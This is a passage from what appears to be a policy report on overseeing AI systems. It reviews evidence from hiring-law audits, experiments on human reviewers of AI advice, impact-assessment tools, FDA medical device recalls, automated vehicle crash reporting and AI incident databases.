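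The auditors could examine these companies more thoroughly than students could, but they still called the 17 cases potential breaches. A group of 32 companies is also too small to give a reliable rate for the whole city, especially if they were not chosen at random. The comparison is more informative about the department's reviews than about employers. The auditors found 17 times as many problems as the department did at the same companies, so the department's low count is poor evidence of compliance.

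According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department handled complaints inadequately and had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. Employers that published nothing were therefore harder to catch than those that published a flawed audit. Complaints could never have solved this on their own, because applicants who receive no notice often don't know that a tool screened them.

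The city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. More inspections would help, but the department would still have to guess which employers to inspect. The city could instead require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses software to screen applicants and, if it considers the software exempt, to explain why. Some employers would answer falsely, but it is easier to prove that a declaration is false than to work out what a missing one means.

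## Experiments on human overseers and on writers of assessments

An employer's published policy may let recruiters overrule its software, but it doesn't show whether they notice when they should. Article 14 of the AI Act assumes that a trained person can catch errors the provider did not remove, and impact assessments similarly assume that a structured form helps people foresee harm. Researchers can test both assumptions by giving some people a system with known faults, or a form to fill in, and comparing them with people who work without it.

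### Hiring and lending with fair or discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested the first assumption on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how the test worked.

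To get applicants whose real performance they knew, the researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which each received a loan, saw it triple, and decided how much to repay. They then trained models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

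Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times. About a third had advice from a fair model, about a third had advice from a generic model, and the rest had none. The researchers told those with advice which kind of model it came from, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and lenders earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

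The researchers measured how much an applicant's gender and nationality affected the choice when other characteristics were equal. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women. The generic AI turned it into a preference for men and also led to discrimination against Italians. The longer official report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), describes only a weaker preference for women in one passage, and it reports the reversal mainly among male professionals. It also reports that the generic AI disadvantaged Italians.

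The professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. But weak influence can still do a lot of harm if it always favors the same group. If advice changed only five decisions in a hundred, always from a woman to a man, women would lose 500 jobs over 10,000 decisions.

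Ignoring the advice also cost the professionals money. Lenders with the generic AI got back about 110 points for every 100 they lent, roughly the same as lenders without AI. They would have got back 120 by always following its advice, though this advantage may be overstated because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants. Following the fair AI's recommendations would have returned 115, so the discriminatory advice was more profitable, and the experiment imposed no penalty for discriminating.

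People who used the fair AI did not rate it as fairer than users of the generic AI rated theirs, although the researchers had explained the difference. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it. An employer may therefore learn very little by asking its recruiters how much the ranking influences them.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They thought they were better than AI at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities, but wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule it and feedback on how their decisions turned out. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent the whole group, but their answers suggest that an employer's instructions influence decisions at least as much as a recruiter's own sense of fairness.

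The professionals saw only the six characteristics that the generic model also used, so they had no extra information to correct it with. This limits what the experiment can establish about oversight in general, because in practice a recruiter can read a cover letter or telephone a former employer.

### Risk scores and racially biased recommendations

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen reported a related problem in experiments on the risk scores that some US courts use. According to *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), they found that people who saw a score were more likely to predict a higher risk of reoffending for Black defendants. The participants in this line of research were online workers rather than judges, and results on race were mixed. Dressel and Farid, for instance, found that race did not influence people's predictions.

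A newer hiring experiment found a much stronger effect than the Joint Research Centre did. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each round they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too in up to 90% of cases. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

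Differences between the candidates probably explain much of the gap from the 55% in the European experiment. Wilson and colleagues matched the résumés for quality, so participants had little reason to reject a recommendation. In the European experiment, the applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had firm views about all three. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to what happens when an AI recommends someone plainly unqualified. It is more relevant to applicants near a cut-off, who are often about equally good. A biased ranking can decide which of them get an interview.

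Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they screened résumés. This made them 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, a useful effect but much smaller than that of the biased advice.

### When a human reviewer helps

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes that oversight works only if errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions are effective. Recent studies give some idea of when these conditions are met.

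The best evidence that people can improve on an algorithm comes from a field trial in child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that used past records to predict how likely a child was to be taken into foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions and were free to ignore it.

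The trial covered 4,681 children. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among those whose teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams chose better among families with similar scores, rather than simply investigating the children with the highest scores. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those in which the teams' notes recorded uncertainty.

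The social workers knew what the caller had just reported, which was not an input to the algorithm. Their notes suggest that the score saved them effort in piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on what had changed. They also discussed each case as a group. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone, but the trial could not test this because the agency could not legally let the algorithm decide. The apparent reduction in differences between ethnic groups was not statistically significant. The trial also did not test whether workers could spot a faulty score, an ability that Article 14 requires of overseers.

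Medical studies come closer to testing that, because a doctor can often check the AI against a scan or a tissue sample. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists adopted its error to the patient's detriment in only 12. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found that in about 7% of cases AI advice led people into errors they would otherwise have avoided. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them more severe.

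Doctors did much worse when wrong advice looked well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. They resisted the model's wrong advice 92% of the time when it cited no source that supported its answer, but only 35% of the time when a cited source seemed to support it. The physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so the comparison does not prove that adding a citation causes the whole drop. But it fits an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which visual explanations failed to protect clinicians from systematically biased advice. Explanations can also make an error more persuasive, although regulators tend to regard them as a safeguard.

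Discrimination in hiring is harder to detect than a missed tumour, because a single application does not reveal it. There may also be no agreed right answer about what is fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether a deployer's overseer would be bound by the provider's idea of fairness.

Recruiters can still improve a list if they spend time on it. Kaya and Bogers (*Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, 2026) analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can look through an AI's list of 100 candidates or search for themselves. They divided women's chance of selection by men's, much as New York's auditors do. The table shows the results.

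| Who chose the candidates | Ratio for women |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its highest-ranked candidates) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list, then searched | 0.85 |

The last two rows are hard to compare because recruiters decided when to use the list, partly according to the industry. The ratio is also based on all CVs in the database, so a group of jobs with more vacancies in male-dominated trades would have a lower ratio even if recruiters treated everyone alike. A comparison within the same jobs is more reliable. Where recruiters used the list, the AI's highest-ranked candidates had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79. The site hid names and photographs, so recruiters did not raise the ratio by looking for women's names. Kaya works for Jobindex. The company does not know who was hired,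 so the study cannot show whether the fairer lists led to fairer hiring.

Overseers also need the authority to act on what they notice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overruling the system not harm the careers of staff whom managers judge by how many cases they process, and that training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong. Both recommendations are sensible, but more overruling is not always better. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms, which found that managers who made more exceptions to the results of a job test tended to make worse hires.

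These findings suggest that the retail chain with the ranking software should give its recruiters information the software lacks and enough time to use it, but should not rely on them to find discrimination.

### Do forms and language models help people foresee harm?

Writers of impact assessments, by contrast, must imagine errors that have not happened yet. *Farsight* (2024) tested three aids for this on 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. The first, Farsight, is a program that appears beside the window where a developer writes instructions for a language model. It shows news reports of related AI failures and uses a language model to suggest how people might use the product, whom it could affect and how it might harm them. The second, Farsight Lite, is a simpler version. The third, a written guide that combined questions from Microsoft with a list of 20 kinds of harm,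 most resembles an official assessment template.

Participants first listed possible harms from a program that summarises emails, without help. They then did the same for a program that detects toxic language, using Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide, and finally worked unaided on a program that summarises articles. Those who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.4 more harms in the final task than in the first, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.0 more. The written guide made almost no difference. During the aided task, participants using either version of Farsight listed on average about four more harms than those using the guide.

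To judge quality, seven researchers rated all 989 harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid had helped identify them. The additional harms were on average no more likely or severe than the others. Listing four more harms may add an important one or make the important ones harder to find.

The language model did widen the range of problems people considered. Before using an aid, most participants first thought about technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them first thought about the people who would use the product, and Farsight especially led them to consider people who would never use it. When the model suggested that an HR department might screen job applicants for toxic behaviour, one participant realised that the classifier might wrongly reject people from under-represented groups and so undermine the company's efforts to hire them.

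But a tool that broadens each person's list of harms can still narrow the range of harms an industry looks for. If fifty providers of hiring software ask the same model for possible harms, they may all receive the same fifteen and overlook a sixteenth. The researchers worry that a model's biases could draw too much attention to particular harms. A team could reduce this risk by writing its own list before consulting the model, and by asking people the system would affect.

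The weak result for the written guide does not prove that official forms are useless. Participants had at most 25 minutes with the guide, whereas a department that completes Canada's questionnaire has far more time and knows much more about its own system. The researchers also suspect that the guide overloaded some participants, though several described its categories as a "mental checklist".

### How far assessors agree

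The seven raters in the Farsight study often disagreed, even though all had experience in responsible AI. One participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation. On a scale from 1 to 4, three raters rated the likelihood of this harm 1, 4 and 3, and its severity 1, 3 and 4.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. If two assessors each called half of 100 harms severe, they would agree on about 50 by chance, and a kappa of 0.09 would mean that they agreed on only four or five more.

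Most of the laws described earlier depend on judgements of this kind. In Canada, a single point can move a system to a different level, so the safeguards a claimant receives may depend on who filled in the form. However, the raters had only a sentence or two about each harm and no detailed scoring rules, so assessors with a full technical file and shared definitions might agree much more often. Regulators could test this cheaply by giving the same files to two notified bodies, or to two Canadian peer reviewers, and publishing how often their conclusions differ.

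### What a field trial would need

Most of these experiments were short and had low stakes. The recruiters in the European experiment earned about €6 on average and chose people to do sums, and Farsight's users assessed products they were not going to launch. No participant risked a reprimand for overruling the system too often or a lawsuit for following it. Attention may also decline over months of routine work, which an hour-long session cannot show. It is hard to predict whether the experiments overstate or understate how careful people are in practice, since real responsibility could make them more careful and real workloads could make them less so.

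A better trial would take place at an employer or public office that already uses such a system. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people who work alone with people who see the AI's prediction, with or without evidence for it. It also recommends recording how long people take, how often they correct the system and how serious the remaining errors are. The organisers should also randomly vary the time allowed per file and the authority to overrule the system, because organisations control both.

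The trial would have to be large, because good systems make few errors. Suppose reviewers with little time catch 50% of errors and the organisers want to know whether more time raises this to 60%. They would need nearly 400 errors in each group. If the system were wrong in 2.3% of cases, as in the lung pathology trial, each group would have to review about 17,000 files. Organisers could reduce the number of files by adding invented applications with known errors, which would also avoid exposing real applicants to deliberate mistakes. They would have to keep the share of errors realistic, since reviewers who find mistakes often will soon look harder than they normally would.

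The results should come from a source that the reviewers do not control. Grimon and Mills used hospital records, which the child protection agency had no part in writing. A hiring trial could have an independent panel read a random sample of rejected applications, and compare outcomes between groups.

Researchers could test assessment forms by randomly assigning different ones to similar teams before their systems go into use, then comparing the harms each team listed with the complaints and incidents that followed. This would show whether the teams had foreseen what happened, which a panel of raters cannot judge in advance. The trial would take several years and depend on good monitoring, because a predicted harm that occurred but went unrecorded would count as a false alarm.

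## Evidence from deployed medical devices and automated vehicles

US regulators have years of records on medical AI and automated vehicles in ordinary use, whereas experiments on human oversight usually last about an hour. Companies in both fields had to meet safety rules before sale and report harm afterwards well before any general AI law existed. Conditions for incident reporting are also unusually good, because a crash or a missed heart attack usually leaves physical evidence, and someone usually knows about it. If reporting works poorly in these fields, it will probably work worse in hiring.

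### How medical AI reaches the US market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks medical devices, including diagnostic software, before sale. Nearly all AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer compares its product with an earlier device and shows "substantial equivalence". Clearance does not require a prospective test on patients. Devices with no suitable predecessor can go through a separate route, called De Novo, in which the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on such a comparison.

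*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next. A company might compare its new fracture detector with a 2021 product, whose maker had compared it with a 2017 program that highlighted suspicious areas on X-rays. If nobody tested the 2017 program on patients, all three can be on sale without having been tested on patients. Comparison is a reasonable way to check a small variation on a well-understood product, and it is much cheaper than a clinical trial, but it only shows that the new device resembles the old one.

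Software also changes after clearance, and a significant change would normally need a new application. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA authorises certain future changes as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says a plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact.

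For the fracture detector, a plan might allow the company to retrain the model every quarter on X-rays from new makes of scanner. The company would test each new version on 2,000 images never used for training. It would release the version only if it found at least 90% of fractures and raised no more false alarms than the one in use. Otherwise, hospitals would keep the old version. Retraining the software to detect tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

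Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, companies approve such plans themselves, whereas the FDA can reject one that is too broad. The recall studies discussed below use data from before the FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024, so they provide little evidence on whether the plans make updates safer.

### The Epic sepsis model

One well-known failure involved software that the FDA had not cleared. Epic, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, also supplied a model that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

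The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but caught only 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Staff who followed up every alert would have examined about eight patients for each one with sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the 843 patients, and only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic had reported much better results. The usual measure is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. Epic's documents reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, while Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

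The result comes from one hospital and a version that Epic has since replaced, so it doesn't show how current products perform. But the researchers' method is still relevant. They used the hospital's own records to compare the alerts with what happened to thousands of patients. Incident reports would probably not have revealed the problem, because a doctor who recognises sepsis without an alert has no particular reason to report the missing alert.

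### Recalls of AI devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. A US recall can mean either removing a product or correcting it where it is installed.

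Those 60 devices had 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through 510(k). This figure counts recalls, so a device with a dozen recalls counts twelve times. Counted by device, about 3.4% had a first recall within one year and another 3.1% within the following two years. The risk of a first recall was therefore highest in the first year, and a more demanding test before sale might have caught some of the faults behind these early recalls.

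Devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, or giving devices a clearance that lapses unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which the researchers think may reflect investor pressure to launch quickly. However, these companies may have more customers who notice faults and larger departments that handle recalls.

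A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between clinical evidence and recalls. It covered 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a reported clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one, and 7.2% for the 180 devices on which this information was missing.

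Much of this difference may come from other characteristics of the devices. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for those, missing information was associated with a 39% higher rate of recall, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. Devices that combine software with hardware had about 4.5 times the recall rate of software alone, and the evidence for that difference was much stronger. These studies provide only modest support for the plausible idea that clinical tests prevent later recalls. They also overlap, because Ren and colleagues took their recall data from Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, and Lee and colleagues studied mostly the same devices.

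Half of the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study had been on the market for at least 458 days before the recall, and a quarter for about three years or more. A low recall rate is hard to interpret, because a company that never checks its software will not find the faults that would lead to a recall.

### What adverse-event reports contain

US device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. This requirement covers near misses, which the AI Act does not. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public.

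*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 of these reports in the FDA's database, from 2010 to 2023, to AI devices. Of these, 594 concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor. The counts don't show that these two are the most dangerous, because their manufacturers may have more users or report more conscientiously, and some of the glucose reports describe user mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A system that lets hospital staff monitor patients' hearts remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

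None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, 73% do not record whether the person reporting was a health professional, and 32% have no date. Location is particularly important for AI because a model that works well in one population may work badly in another. The categories can also be misleading. The database includes two deaths, but there is no indication in either report that the device contributed.

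Recalls often happen without any such report. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database and the safety notices published by 18 European countries, and found no entry in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some reports, but manufacturers or the FDA still seem to learn of many faults in other ways, such as internal tests.

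The most serious limitation is that some errors are not visible in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease. If only 30 have it, the software is badly wrong, but no individual result proves this, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy. A doctor whose patient turns out to be healthy therefore sees what looks like an ordinary false alarm and has no reason to report it.

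### How many patients monitoring needs

To find errors like this, someone has to compare the software's output with confirmed results for many patients. Suppose a diagnostic program missed 10% of cases in its original tests, and a hospital wants to notice if that rises to 15%. The number of confirmed cases it needs is roughly

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old rate of missed cases, 0.10, and p₁ is the new one, 0.15. Setting z₁ at 1.645 keeps the risk of a false alarm at about 5% (a one-sided test at the 5% level). Setting z₂ at 0.842 gives the hospital an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power). The formula gives about 250 cases. The hospital would expect 25 misses among them at the old rate and would raise the alarm at about 33.

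If 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital must follow about 12,500 patients to find 250 who have it. At 1,000 patients a month, that takes about a year, and the hospital would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the problem.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% requires about 1,470 cases, or roughly 74,000 patients, which would take this hospital six years. The hospital would need ten years to detect the original rise within a group that makes up a tenth of its patients.

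Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If the hospital tested twelve separate batches of 250 cases and nothing had changed, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. It could reduce that chance by setting a stricter threshold, but would then need more cases.

Forty such hospitals pooling their data could collect results for 12,500 patients in about ten days. This is a good reason to give the main monitoring duty to the manufacturer, who supplies all of them. A fault that affected only one hospital, for example because of its old scanner, would still not show up in the pooled figure, so someone would also have to compare the hospitals.

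### Results that arrive late or never

The calculation assumes that the hospital eventually learns who had the disease. For a fracture, that may take days, but a cancer the software missed may not cause symptoms for two years. By then, the manufacturer may have updated the model several times, so the result applies to a version no longer in use.

Other results never arrive, and most of the missing ones are the software's errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a disease. The software flags 1,000 patients, including 170 who are ill, and clears the other 9,000, including 30 who are ill, so it misses 15% of cases. Doctors test everyone it flagged and confirm all 170 cases. Of the 30 patients it missed, ten come back with symptoms within six months, while the rest go to another hospital or have not noticed anything yet. The hospital's records now show 180 cases and ten misses, a miss rate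 of 5.6%. The software missed 10% of cases in its original tests, so the records suggest it has improved when it has become worse.

The hospital could test a random sample of the patients the software cleared, but a sample of 1,000 would include only about three who were ill. Testing them costs a lot and may be unpleasant or risky for the healthy ones. For X-rays, a second doctor can read the images without harming the patients.

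Treatment can also distort the result. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the record may show a false alarm even though the treatment prevented the illness. Hospitals can watch for faster signals that don't require a diagnosis, such as a sudden jump in the share of patients flagged, but a jump could mean either that the software has become less accurate or that patients are sicker.

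### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, much as most providers under the AI Act will assess their own systems. The standards mostly cover the vehicle and its equipment. For example, a driverless car without windscreen wipers needs an exemption, according to *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) by the car repairers' association ASA. No federal test measures how well the software drives, though the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) plans to consult on one.

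NHTSA has relied more on reports after crashes. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that happen while automation is engaged or within 30 seconds after it disengages. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and brake while a human driver watches the road.

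The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies report less serious crashes of these systems monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or in some other circumstances, such as when no other vehicle was involved. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day.

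According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the amendment reduces unnecessary burdens while keeping the safety benefits. For example, companies no longer have to file a monthly report when nothing has happened, and usually only one company reports each crash. These changes seem sensible. The $1,000 reporting threshold is more questionable, because minor scrapes can reveal a fault before someone gets hurt. It also makes trends harder to interpret, since a fall in reports after June 2025 may come from the new rule rather than safer cars.

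The reports have led to corrections. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes that the agency identified, mostly in Dallas, involving cars using Avride's software. Some of the cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, and all had a human safety monitor in the driver's seat. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026, and in August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software. Avride said its incidents had become less frequent relative to its mileage. Even if that is true, the fault still needed correcting, and NHTSA could find it without knowing the mileage.

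### Are automated cars safer?

Researchers need to know how far vehicles drove to compare companies, or to compare software with human drivers, but NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage or fleet size. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore argues that crash reports work well for spotting problems but are not enough on their own to compare risks.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, was able to compare one company's crash rate with that of human drivers. Human crash statistics cover crashes reported to the police, while the Standing General Order also covers much less serious ones. Researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a person would probably have reported. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 22% met this standard, including 89 crashes of Waymo vehicles and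 50 of Cruise vehicles. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo because Cruise's mileage was not available.

Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while driverless, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, and it would still be 37% lower if the researchers had misjudged and missed half of its reportable crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

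This is good evidence that one company's cars crashed less often than human drivers in those years. Gathering it took researchers a lot of manual work, and Teoh and colleagues call their method of coding the descriptions "unsustainable" as fleets grow (*Rise of the Machines*, 2026). The institute also considers federal monitoring inadequate for a large expansion of driverless cars (CollisionWeek, *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers*, 2026).

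Without mileage, crash records can show what kinds of crash driverless cars have, but not how often they crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, assembled 2,450 crashes from the federal files and used a language model to sort them by type. For 2021 to 2024, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

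Jang also found that the crash data are easy to misread. Waymo records its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise recorded a remote one, so a researcher who selects only crashes with no operator gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Towing is also an unreliable sign of severity, because companies may send a tow truck for a lightly damaged car that can't resume driving by itself.

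The companies write the crash descriptions themselves and often leave out facts that appear elsewhere on the same form. Among crashes where the form named a police agency, Jang's model classed 46% as not reportable to the police, because the description mentioned neither the police nor another reason to report. The companies' wording also affected the model's classifications. Data on the point of impact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model, working from the company's text, classed only seven that way.

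Some dangerous behaviour doesn't lead to a crash. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said that driverless cars showed a "clear pattern" of interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). A stationary car that delays an ambulance without touching anything has not crashed under the Standing General Order, even if the patient dies. NHTSA can investigate such cases, but it has to learn about them from other sources.

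### Cruise's incomplete reports

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise filed one report within the one-day deadline then in force and another after ten days. It did not mention the dragging in either, although the order required companies to describe what happened after a crash. Cruise disclosed it in an updated report the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

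NHTSA discovered the omission by watching a video it had requested from Cruise. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. It maintained that it had carried out a reasonable review in good faith. It also added details to four reports on other crashes.

The omission concealed the part of the crash most relevant to the software, because a human driver caused the first collision but the automated system moved the car afterwards. An authority that had only the written reports might have concluded that Cruise's car played little part in the crash. This is a strong argument for letting authorities obtain logs and recordings directly, and for having them do so routinely after the worst incidents, before anyone suspects a false report.

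The settlement also required Cruise to report its mileage, how many vehicles it operated, whether they were driverless, its software updates and its traffic violations. NHTSA evidently considered this information useful for supervision but still does not require it from every company.

### Collections built from the news

For most kinds of AI, no authority collects incident reports, so researchers rely on databases built mainly from news articles. The best known are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares how the two work. The table compares both databases with the mandatory reporting systems.

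| | Who supplies the information | What qualifies | Number of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FDA device reports** | Manufacturers, importers, health facilities and some users | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 943 on AI devices, 2010–2023 |
| **Standing General Order** | Companies named by NHTSA | Crash above a set threshold | 2,450 crashes of automated driving systems, 2021–2026 |
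| **AI Incident Database** | Volunteers, with human editors | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | 1,460 incidents in 2026 |
| **OECD monitor** | Software that sorts news stories | Harm from AI, or a hazard that could lead to it | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in 2026 |

The two news collections differ so much in size partly because they count incidents differently. The OECD's software groups related articles over four days, so a lawsuit reported a month after an accident can be counted as a second incident. Editors at the AI Incident Database combine such stories, but Mengesha and colleagues report that only 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its submissions. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, add that the submissions come almost entirely from English-language media. One frequent contributor told them that the search for articles on an incident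 ended when the articles stopped being interesting or time ran out.

News collections cover every kind of AI, and journalists can publish what a company would prefer to leave out. But these collections favour famous companies and surprising events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which studied 1,901 incidents, warns that they over-represent large, English-speaking firms. The federal files include thousands of minor car crashes that newspapers would not have covered.

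Counts from the news are a poor measure of whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. The 2025 entries included composite stories, one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, so much of the increase may reflect what became public that year.

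The researchers recommend estimating harm and use separately, as epidemiologists do. If recorded harm doubles while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third, even though the problem appears to be growing in the headlines. Without reasonable estimates of use, they would rather give no answer than treat missing data as a lack of harm.

### Harms that no victim can see

An incident reaches a database only if someone detects the harm, recognises that AI caused it, records it and tells others, and the database then picks up the report. If each of these five steps succeeded half the time, about 3% of incidents would reach the database.

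A biased rejection usually goes unnoticed because the applicant sees only an ordinary rejection letter. Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar case in which a credit-scoring model penalises people from certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. Gradual harms are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report.

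Neither kind of collection would therefore contain much evidence about hiring software, even if the software discriminated widely. Reporting duties such as Article 73 of the AI Act have the same weakness. A car's sensors record a collision whether or not the operator is looking for one, but software that ranks applicants has no equivalent means of recording discrimination.

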